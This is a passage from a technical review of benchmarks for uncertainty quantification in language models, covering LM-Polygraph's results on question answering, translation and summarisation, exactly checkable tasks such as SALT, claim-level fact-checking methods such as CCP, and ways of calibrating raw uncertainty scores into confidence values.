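A judge can also share a bias with an uncertainty method. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same model both labels the answers and helps compute the uncertainty scores. They also suggest that vocabulary and writing style could affect both a judge and a method that has the model state its confidence in words. Such biases are harder to find than length bias because nobody knows in advance what to measure.

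In LM-Polygraph's translation results, the ranking depended on the quality metric. Vashurin and colleagues found no clear winner with COMET, but with AlignScore the winners were black-box methods that use an NLI model to compare samples. AlignScore's training included natural language inference, so it may make some of the same mistakes as these methods. Or it may be better than COMET at detecting changes of meaning, which these methods also measure. Human ratings of the same translations could separate the two explanations.

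LM-Polygraph uses AlignScore on five of its seven datasets, but the evidence about AlignScore conflicts. Santilli and colleagues found that it was one of the two functions closest to human labels, while Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it always ordered the methods differently from the other functions. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the small version of AlignScore with its default settings and think that adjustments might improve the agreement. The comparison with human labels is more direct evidence, but it covers only short answers from one model, so it is weak evidence about summaries or translations.

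### What averaging several judges gains

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating a method's AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a margin of about ±0.08, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

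The standard deviation halves because of how it was estimated. Each answer had 14 judgements, which gave 14 AUROCs, and the estimate came from repeatedly drawing some of these at random, with replacement. The average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. The result therefore shows how much the choice of judge matters, but not whether the judges share errors. If they all reject correct answers that are unusually long, averaging will keep that bias while reducing the margin of error.

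Averaging AUROCs across judges also does not correct the bias towards 0.5 that labelling errors cause. Suppose five judges each mislabel 10% of answers at random, in a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores about 0.74 with each judge, so the average is also 0.74. If the judges voted on each answer and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and the method would score 0.79. Real judges often fail on the same questions, so the gain from voting would be smaller. Averaging is enough to rank methods if the errors are random, but voting gives a better estimate of a method's true AUROC.

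Using several judges is affordable in either case. All the judgements in the study cost about $40, because a judge reads a short text and writes only a word or two. Expense is therefore a weak reason for suites to keep relying on a single judge.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tests that don't require judging the answer. In one, the method should give higher uncertainty to questions with no answer. In another, they shuffle some of the words in a passage, and uncertainty should rise with the share shuffled. The labels are reliable, but the tests measure a different ability. Length normalisation helped when they shuffled words but hurt in practically all the other tests, so a good result here is weak evidence that a method can detect wrong answers.

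Elo ratings, a system from chess, summarise results across many tests. Each combination of model and dataset is a match between two methods, won by the one with the higher AUROC. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning a match. Elo can compare methods that were tested on only partly overlapping datasets, which mean rank can't easily do, but a win by 0.001 AUROC counts the same as a win by 0.10.

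### Tasks with exactly checkable answers

A suite can avoid judges by using tasks that a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used COLLIE and BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems in which an answer is correct if the code passes all its tests. Accurate labels remove one source of disagreement, but the best method still changed from one kind of task to another. Simple methods were often competitive.

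Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, apply the same idea to long outputs. Their benchmark, SALT, generates new problems by program, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Six tasks make up the main results:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
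- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing the truth values of variables from logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing all the words of one category, such as animals, in a passage

Each problem has one correct output, which SALT splits into small units such as the entries of a matrix. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the reference unit in the same position, so −135 gets no credit when the answer is 135. This labels over 50,000 units without a human or model judge.

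Amit and colleagues show why accurate labels matter most for the best methods. If 10% of labels in a balanced dataset are wrong at random, a perfect method's AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.90, while a method no better than chance stays at 0.50. Errors on the most influential answers have a larger effect. In a dataset of 2,000 answers, 20 such errors can shift an AUROC by up to 0.02, enough to reverse a close result.

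Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores computed from token probabilities beat the confidence models stated when asked. The best score for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens, which orders units the same way as sequence probability. This score depends on length, but length bias in the labels cannot have inflated its result, because the labels are exact. The result supports sequence probability over perplexity and entropy, but not over Deg or semantic entropy, because the study did not include sample-diversity methods.

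Even the better scores were poor at identifying individual errors. When Amit and colleagues compared units only within the same output, many models had AUROCs of just 0.45 to 0.70. Ranking worked better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. Models trained to reason were more accurate than matching versions without this training, but their confidence usually separated right units from wrong ones less well.

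Exact labels still depend on the choice of scoring rule. Suppose a model leaves out the tenth letter of a DNA sequence but converts the rest correctly. Every later letter is one place too early, so SALT marks most of them as wrong. The model had little reason to be uncertain about those letters, so a good uncertainty method loses points. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two sequences before comparing them, which raised the measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number. The strict rule is reasonable for matrices, but less so for a list of animals.

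The other limitation is that the results may not apply fully to ordinary questions. Amit and colleagues ranked token-probability scores on SALT and on two established benchmarks. For AUROC on whole lines, the SALT ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A developer can use SALT to choose a score for calculations or code, but would still need judged answers to choose one for factual questions.

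## LM-Polygraph's results on answering, translating and summarising

Vashurin and colleagues ran their white-box tests on two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. They ran their black-box tests on the instruction-tuned versions of both and on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. EigV came first or tied for first on all three datasets with the instruction-tuned Stable LM, but no method led on every dataset with any of the other four models.

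Higher PRR is better. The captions of the detailed tables add "50%", so these results apparently cover only the first half of the rejection curve. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reuses the same seven datasets and has the same limit.

Stable LM's MMLU results show how PRR relates to accuracy. The model got 57% of the questions right. A perfect ranking would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 50%, to about 78%. MSP, with a PRR of 0.52, raises this average to about 68%, and Deg, with a PRR of 0.35, raises it to about 64%.

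### Question answering with the base models

The table gives the PRR of ten of the 28 methods and variants, with the Stable LM score before the Mistral score. Deg here is the version that uses an NLI model's entailment probability, and lexical similarity is the version that uses ROUGE-L.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 8.25 / 7.62 |
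| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 7.88 / 4.88 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 6.25 / 7.38 |
| MSP | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 8.88 / 6.38 |
| CCP | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 7.38 / 7.50 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 8.62 / 7.88 |
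| Perplexity | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 9.25 / 10.62 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.08 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 12.50 / 11.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 24.38 / 22.25 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 23.00 / 24.50 |

With Stable LM, Deg leads on CoQA and TriviaQA, MSP on MMLU, and HUQ-MD on GSM8k. Lexical similarity has the best mean rank, followed by CCP, though neither leads on any dataset. With Mistral, Deg ties with SentenceSAR on CoQA and with SAR on TriviaQA, while CCP leads on MMLU and GSM8k. SAR has the best mean rank.

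Averaged over the four datasets and both models, the top five methods are CCP, MSP, HUQ-MD, SAR and lexical similarity. Their averages are all between 0.44 and 0.45, so their order means very little. The methods differ much more on individual datasets. Choosing the best method for each dataset would give an average of just over 0.50 with either model, whereas the best single method averages 0.43 with Stable LM and 0.48 with Mistral.

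On MMLU, methods that use token probabilities do better than those that measure diversity across samples. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that this is because one-letter answers vary too little. Suppose the model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.90 on one question and 0.99 on another. MSP gives the two questions different scores. But ten samples would all be the same letter in 35% of runs on the first question and 90% on the second, so Deg would often give both questions a score of zero.

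How well some methods work depends heavily on the model. Mean token entropy is almost useless on MMLU with Stable LM (0.08) but close to the best with Mistral (0.45). On GSM8k, perplexity, which corrects MSP for length, scores 0.08 higher than MSP with Stable LM but 0.16 lower with Mistral. The paper doesn't explain this reversal. Perhaps a long solution was a better sign of an error in Mistral's answers than in Stable LM's.

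HUQ-MD's advantage over perplexity comes from one dataset, GSM8k, where its PRR is 0.07 higher with Stable LM and 0.17 higher with Mistral. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, its PRR is within 0.01 of perplexity's with both models, so adding the Mahalanobis distance from training examples made practically no difference. GSM8k is also the only one of the four where that distance does well by itself. A developer without matching training examples would lose little by using perplexity for short answers.

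P(True) is mostly no better than random, which Vashurin and colleagues think may be due to the small size of the two models.

Deg leads on CoQA in the later benchmark, but it trailed MSP in the first version. The 2023 paper *LM-Polygraph*, which used ROUGE-L as the quality metric, reported CoQA PRRs of 0.14 for Deg and 0.35 for MSP with Vicuna, and 0.12 and 0.44 with LLaMA-2. The later benchmark changed both the models and the quality metric, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which change helped Deg.

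The later tables give nearly every question-answering result a margin of ±0.01, which seems too small if it is meant to cover the random choice of questions. An AUROC computed on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, has a standard error of about 0.011, and PRR's scale is about twice as wide because it runs from 0 to 1 rather than from 0.5 to 1. Results on GSM8k are even less precise because it has only 1,319 test problems. CCP's lead of 0.01 over MSP on MMLU with Mistral is therefore no evidence that CCP is better there, but MSP's lead of 0.17 over Deg with Stable LM is convincing.

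### Translation and summaries

For translations and summaries, the best method often depends on the quality metric. The table lists the best method for each combination of dataset and metric, with MSP for comparison.

| Dataset and quality metric | Leader with Stable LM | Leader with Mistral | MSP (Stable LM / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, COMET | SAR, 0.44 | Mean token entropy, 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
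| French to English, AlignScore | Deg, 0.21 | Eccentricity, 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| German to English, COMET | SAR and MSP, 0.50 | Mean token entropy, 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
| German to English, AlignScore | Deg, 0.31 | Eccentricity, 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | Conditional PMI, 0.61 | Conditional PMI, 0.32 | −0.24 / 0.06 |
| XSum, AlignScore | Semantic entropy and Deg, 0.30 | Number of semantic sets, 0.31 | −0.09 / 0.06 |

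Both models translate well according to COMET and AlignScore, with average quality between 0.81 and 0.88. But the two metrics evidently give their low scores to different translations. On French with Mistral, mean token entropy has nearly twice Deg's PRR under COMET (0.42 against 0.22), but Deg leads under AlignScore (0.22 against 0.14). The AlignScore results for German are the most lopsided. With Stable LM, the three best methods all compare samples with an NLI model and score at least 0.28, while the next best, SAR, scores 0.15. AlignScore's training may favour NLI-based methods.

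SAR is the safest choice based on these results. It ranks first or ties for first under COMET with Stable LM, and with Mistral it trails by 0.08 on French and 0.03 on German. It also has the best mean rank across all six combinations with both models.

In summarisation, higher token probability often went with lower quality. Under AlignScore, mean token entropy has a PRR of −0.41 with Stable LM and −0.33 with Mistral, so keeping the summaries rated most certain would have given worse results than choosing at random. Under ROUGE-L, perplexity has a PRR of 0.20 with Stable LM but −0.19 with Mistral.

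Conditional PMI, a variant of pointwise mutual information, scores highest when ROUGE-L measures quality. With Stable LM, its PRR falls from 0.61 to 0.04 when AlignScore is used instead, which fits Vashurin and colleagues' suspicion that ROUGE-L is at fault. But a flaw in ROUGE-L can't explain its PRR of 0.28 with Mistral under AlignScore, which is close to the best method's 0.31.

The XSum results are weak evidence because the summaries were so bad. Their average AlignScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 with Stable LM and 0.07 with Mistral. Both are base models, and the prompts contained no examples. Since no summary can score below 0, rejecting half of them can at most double the average, so even a perfect method would have raised it to no more than 0.06 or 0.14. A method that is good at finding the least bad of these summaries may not be good at finding errors in a competent model's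 summaries.

### Results by output length

Vashurin and colleagues also group the outputs of both base models by length in characters, with AlignScore as the quality metric throughout:

| Characters | MSP | Perplexity | CCP | HUQ-MD | Semantic entropy | SAR | Deg (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
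| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

MSP falls from 0.71 on the shortest outputs to 0.26 on the longest, and SAR falls from 0.67 to 0.52. Deg is about the same at both ends (0.64 and 0.63), though it varies between 0.56 and 0.78 in between. These results seem at first to strongly support using token probabilities on very short outputs and comparing samples on all others.

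But the scores for long outputs are too high to be consistent with the results for single datasets. The reference summaries and translations average 30 to 34 tokens, so the groups from 86 to 210 characters must contain many summaries and translations. Deg scores 0.77 and 0.78 in these groups, but with AlignScore it never exceeds 0.31 on either task alone. The length table may use the whole rejection curve, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

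The most likely explanation is that the calculation pools the tasks. AlignScore rated the summaries close to 0 and the translations above 0.8, so a method can score well on the mixed group by assigning higher uncertainty to summaries. If every summary had a quality of 0.05 and every translation 0.85, a method that ranked all translations as more certain than all summaries would have a perfect PRR of 1, even if it couldn't distinguish good translations from bad ones.

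Pooling could also explain why HUQ-MD drops to about zero. It uses distances from each dataset's own training examples, which may not be comparable across datasets. On GSM8k alone, which has the longest outputs, it is one of the best methods.

The pooled scores are relevant for a general assistant that receives all kinds of requests, because it is useful to detect the tasks it does badly. For a developer whose system only translates, only the translation results are relevant.

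The choice of similarity measure also matters for long outputs. In the longest group, Deg scores 0.63 with entailment and 0.55 with word overlap, but only 0.20 when it treats two texts as similar unless they contradict each other. That version can miss differences between samples, because two long texts can be about different things without contradicting each other.

### The black-box tests

The black-box tests cover CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. The table compares the best result among the sample-diversity methods with the best among six versions of verbalized confidence.

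| Model | Kind of method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Sample diversity | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Verbalized confidence | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct | Sample diversity | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct | Verbalized confidence | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat | Sample diversity | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat | Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

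Verbalized confidence does worse than other methods on CoQA and TriviaQA for all three models. On MMLU, it does best for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral and ties for best for Stable LM. Averaged over all datasets and models, EigV, Deg and eccentricity with NLI similarity have the best results.

On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, eight of the methods that use repeated answers have the same PRR, 0.29. When answers are single letters, two samples either match or don't, so using different ways to compare them adds almost nothing. If all the samples agree on most questions, these methods can't rank those questions, while a stated confidence can still be 0.8 for one and 0.95 for another.

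The best prompt for eliciting a confidence depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the best prompt on MMLU asks for several candidate answers, then asks for their confidences in a second turn (0.44). The same prompt gives only 0.25 with Mistral, which does best when it reasons first (0.34). The prompts also changed the answers themselves, with Stable LM's accuracy on MMLU ranging from 43% with the reasoning prompt to 56% with the two-turn prompt for several candidates.

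These tests don't include MSP, which was the best method on MMLU with the Stable LM base model and within 0.01 of the best with Mistral. MSP might therefore also beat verbalized confidence on the tuned models where a provider returns token probabilities.

Sample-diversity methods did worse on the tuned models than on the base models. Deg's PRR on TriviaQA fell from 0.67 to 0.52 with Mistral and from 0.63 to 0.56 with Stable LM, and its PRR on MMLU fell by 0.16 with both. This may be because tuning makes a model's samples more alike, but the prompts changed too. Most people use tuned models, so the base-model scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

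### The authors' advice

For short answers, Vashurin and colleagues recommend methods based on token probabilities, because they often match sample-diversity methods with much less computation. The evidence for this is good on multiple-choice questions, but on CoQA and TriviaQA the size of the gap depends on the model. With Mistral, MSP trails Deg by only 0.02 on CoQA and 0.04 on TriviaQA, which hardly justifies generating ten more answers per question. With Stable LM, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.07.

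For longer outputs, LM-Polygraph recommends sample-diversity methods such as semantic entropy, Deg or lexical similarity. This is the least well supported of its recommendations. On GSM8k, which has by far the longest outputs, the best methods are HUQ-MD with Stable LM and CCP with Mistral, neither of which needs extra samples. Deg is among the weaker methods there. On translation, the advice holds when quality is measured with AlignScore, but with COMET, mean token entropy beats all three recommended methods for Mistral. Methods that compare samples do perform better on summarisation, but hardly any of the summaries were good enough to use.

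Vashurin and colleagues name SAR as one of the most effective methods for both short and long outputs. Their results support this except on MMLU, where SAR trails MSP by 0.19 with Stable LM and 0.06 with Mistral. SAR also takes more compute than MSP because it needs extra samples.

They also call MSP "a very strong and robust baseline across all tasks". This is true of question answering and of translation judged by COMET, but on summaries MSP was worse than random with Stable LM and barely better with Mistral. It is still the baseline to include in any new test, since it takes almost no extra computation and many methods that take more fail to beat it on short answers.

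The LM-Polygraph paper generally advises against asking a model to assess itself, except that verbalized confidence may be reasonable for large models such as GPT-4o-mini. The type of question seems to matter at least as much as model size. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also did better on MMLU with verbalized confidence, while GPT-4o-mini did worse with it on both datasets of free-form answers. Verbalized confidence is worth trying even on a small model if the task is to choose among fixed options and the developer can see only the model's text, provided that the developer tests several prompts first.

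## Uncertainty of single claims and readable confidence scores

The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues has separate parts for two problems with uncertainty scores. A single score for a whole biography doesn't show which statement to check, and a raw score such as −6.86 doesn't show how good an answer is likely to be.

### From a biography to scored claims

The claim-level part extends a test that Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced together with CCP. It works as follows:

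1. A model writes biographies of 100 people.
2. GPT-4 splits each biography into short factual claims.
3. The code matches each claim to the tokens that express it in the original text.
4. Most of the uncertainty methods score the claim from the probabilities of those tokens alone. P(True) instead asks the model whether the claim is true.
5. GPT-4 reasons about each claim and labels it supported, unsupported or unknown. The suite drops the unknown claims, which never exceed 8%.
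6. AUROC and PR-AUC measure how well the scores separate unsupported claims from supported ones.

The labelling has to be automatic because every model writes a different text. In earlier work, people labelled biographies written by GPT-3, and researchers computed uncertainty from a second model's probabilities for the same text. Vashurin and colleagues argue that this biases the results, because the second model would have written something else.

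MSP is easy to apply to claims, but a low token probability can have harmless causes. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Only the last matters for fact-checking. CCP is meant to isolate it by ignoring alternative words that would start a different claim and counting synonyms as agreement. In the original version, function words such as "the" always score 1, so they don't affect the claim's score.

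### Results in four languages

The test covers five model-language pairs. The table gives AUROCs, the number of claims, and the share of claims that GPT-4 labelled unsupported.

| | English, Mistral 7B | English, Jais 13B | Arabic, Jais 13B | Russian, Vikhr 7B | Chinese, Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,499 | 1,100 | 1,031 | 3,104 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported | 20.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
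| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| MSP | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

CCP scores highest in every setting except Chinese, where it ties with P(True). Its lead is large with Mistral in English (0.74 against 0.65 for MSP) and with Jais in Arabic, but only 0.03 with Jais in English, which is no larger than the reported error margins.

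Vashurin and colleagues suggest that special fine-tuning may have made Yi better at judging its own claims. But P(True) did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese, so CCP's weak result contributed at least as much to the tie between the two methods. MSP, perplexity and entropy are all close to chance with Yi, so its token probabilities carried little information about errors, and CCP has no other source of information about them. It is unclear whether the model or the language is the cause, because only Jais was tested in two languages.

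### One kind of text and one judge

To check the labels, three annotators per language judged a sample of claims. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 on 97 English claims and 0.89 in each of the other languages (132 Arabic, 275 Russian and 100 Chinese claims). This difference alone can change the AUROCs. If GPT-4's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores and evenly split between the two labels, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.78 in English and 0.72 in Arabic.

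The Russian check has a more serious problem, which is that its sample doesn't match the full set of claims. The annotators found only 15.6% of the 275 sampled claims false, and GPT-4 disagreed with them on 11%, so GPT-4 could have marked at most about 27% of the sample as unsupported. It marked 58.6% of the full set as unsupported, and that gap is too large to be chance if the sample was random. The sample may have come from other biographies. Either way, it is weak evidence that the Russian labels are right.

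GPT-4 may also make the same factual errors as the models whose claims it labels. Vashurin and colleagues do not describe giving it any reference text to check claims against. If a wrong birthplace is common on the web, a model may generate it with high probability and GPT-4 may label it correct, which would make every method based on token probabilities look better than it is.

Biographies also suit CCP well. Many of their claims depend on one name, number or date, so swapping a single word produces a clear contradiction. An explanation of why a bridge collapsed has fewer such words, so good results on biographies may not carry over to it. All the claims for one model come from only 100 biographies, and a model that confuses two people may get many claims wrong at once, so a resampling test should draw whole biographies rather than single claims.

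### Checking claims against sampled answers

Vashurin and colleagues left out sample-diversity methods because a second sampled biography may not mention the claim. Later work avoids this problem by testing whether each sampled text supports the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compare several such tests in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, all available in their open-source toolkit UQLM.

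Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered two sets of prompts, one for 500 biographies and one for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one main answer and ten further samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and compared each one with the subject's Wikipedia article.

The simplest method, claim-response entailment, uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that each sampled answer entails the claim, then averages these probabilities. Entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give a confidence of 0.6. The graph-based methods collect the distinct claims from all the samples, link each claim to the answers that support it, and give higher confidence to claims that are more central in the graph. The question-based methods turn each claim into a question, ask it several times and compare the replies.

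The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each kind of method. The costs assume ten samples and an answer with 25 claims, which is about average. The question-based method uses one question per claim and generates six replies.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra generations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
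| Graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Question-based | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The graph-based methods never lead by more than 0.01, which hardly justifies nearly three times as many generations. Claim-response entailment needs only about five samples, because using more improved its AUROC by less than 0.01.

The question-based methods fail partly because single claims are too small to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she was also a comedian and a writer, so different replies don't show that the claim is false. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer.

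Two of the similarity measures compared treat omissions differently. Plain entailment gives a claim a low score if the other samples don't mention it. Contrasted entailment divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities, so an omission lowers the score much less. Plain entailment did better for all five models on both sets of prompts. With GPT-4o-mini's biographies, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for contrasted entailment. This suggests that a claim is more likely to be false if other samples leave it out, so the omissions that seemed to rule out sampling are useful evidence.

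The study also tests how much the results depend on the choice of text and judge. Claim-response entailment fell from 0.79 on biographies to 0.67 on science and geography with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This drop of 0.12 is larger than CCP's lead of 0.09 over MSP on Mistral's English biographies. The choice of judge mattered less. GPT-4o relabelled samples of 400 claims from each of four models and agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them. Two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer. They did not check the true-or-false labels by hand, so the two judges could still have made the same mistakes.

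Claim scores can also improve an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 errors, but also about 27 of the 72 correct claims.

### Newer tests of CCP

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) tests CCP on two other datasets, MUCH and Mu-SHROOM, with 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had the best overall performance, ahead of the paper's own new method, KTC. This is better evidence for CCP than the original tests, because these researchers had no stake in CCP doing well.

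When CCP flagged only enough claims to catch up to a fifth of the false ones, an average of 69% of the flagged claims were false, compared with 78% for KTC. CCP also requires many NLI comparisons, which can take longer than generating the text, although Vashurin and colleagues list its compute requirements as low. Its NLI models were trained on English text, which makes it noticeably less reliable in other languages, according to Dentan and colleagues.

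KTC replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens such as "699" and "499" tend to appear next to the same words because one can take the other's place, so KTC treats them as contradicting each other. "An" and "the" appear next to different words, so KTC treats a choice between them as harmless. The score is high only if the language model spreads its probability over tokens that contradict each other. KTC on a CPU is at least 8.2 times as fast as comparable methods on a GPU.

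Neither study shows whether CCP or claim-response entailment is the better choice for a developer who can use both. Dentan and colleagues tested only white-box methods, Bouchard and colleagues tested only black-box methods, and the two studies used different claims.

### From raw scores to confidence

A method can rank claims well but give useless confidence values. PageRank, one of the graph-based methods, had an AUROC of 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 0.71. Its scores add up to 1 over the whole network, so each claim gets a tiny score even if it is almost certainly true.

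Vashurin and colleagues test four ways to turn the raw scores of whole outputs into a confidence between 0 and 1. All four need a calibration set, a group of outputs set aside for fitting the conversion. Suppose it contains six answers with these uncertainty and quality scores:

| Uncertainty | Quality | Linear | Quantile | Binned | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
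| 2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.052 | 0.072 |

Linear scaling gives the lowest uncertainty a confidence of 1 and the highest a confidence of 0, with the rest in proportion. A single extremely high uncertainty therefore pushes the confidence of all the other answers towards 1. Quantile scaling sets confidence to the share of calibration answers with a higher uncertainty, so the size of an extreme value doesn't matter. Neither method takes the quality of the answers into account, so if every answer in the set were wrong, both would still give some of them a high confidence.

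The other two methods, which Vashurin and colleagues call performance-calibrated confidence (PCC), estimate the expected quality at each level of uncertainty. Binned PCC groups answers with similar uncertainty and uses each group's average quality as the confidence score for its answers. With two answers per group, the averages are 0.55, 0.80 and 0.25. The answers with uncertainties of 3 and 4 now rank above those with 1 and 2, reversing their original order.

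Isotonic PCC fits a curve that can only fall as uncertainty rises. In the example, the qualities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 break this rule, so it merges them into their average, 0.6. Ordinary isotonic regression would give all three answers a confidence of 0.6 and lose their order. The centred version that Vashurin and colleagues use places the 0.6 at the middle of the three, at an uncertainty of 3, and draws straight lines to the neighbouring points. This gives the answers on either side 0.75 and 0.50, which preserves the original order.

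Binned PCC has the lowest squared error in the table, but it was fitted to these same six answers, and with only two answers per group it closely follows chance variation. In the benchmark, which measures error on separate test data, both kinds of PCC were clearly better than linear and quantile scaling for almost all uncertainty methods.

Linear, quantile and isotonic conversion left PRR almost unchanged. The largest loss was 0.03, for isotonic PCC on one version of eccentricity, and no other change exceeded 0.002. Binning had much larger effects, lowering the PRR of the number of semantic sets by 0.38 and raising that of P(True) by 0.78. P(True) had often ranked answers worse than chance, and binning can reverse such a ranking because it learns from the calibration set which scores go with good answers. Isotonic PCC can't do this, and if quality rises with uncertainty throughout the calibration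 set, it gives every answer about the same confidence.

I agree with Vashurin and colleagues that isotonic PCC is the best default of the four. But they fitted the conversions to AlignScore, so a confidence of 0.6 predicts an AlignScore of 0.6, not a 60% chance that the answer is right. They also fitted them to all the tasks together, so a summary and a translation with the same raw uncertainty get the same confidence, even though the benchmark's summaries scored close to 0 and its translations above 0.8. A developer should fit the conversion to labelled examples from the task at hand.

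A threshold on the raw score may be enough for a system that only has to flag doubtful claims. Bouchard and colleagues chose thresholds for Llama 4's claims on one of two sets of prompts and applied them to the other. For claim-response entailment, the F1-score fell by no more than 0.03, and they conclude that thresholds transfer well between subjects. This is weak evidence, because about 73% of the claims about science and geography were right, and accepting every claim would give an F1-score of about 0.85, which no tuned threshold exceeded.

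A threshold tuned for one uncertainty method can work badly for another. In a test on whole sentences from biographies, applying a threshold tuned for a question-based method to an entailment method lowered the latter's F1-score from 0.63 to 0.40. Isotonic PCC would reduce this problem because it expresses every method's scores as expected quality.

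## Other open-source toolkits

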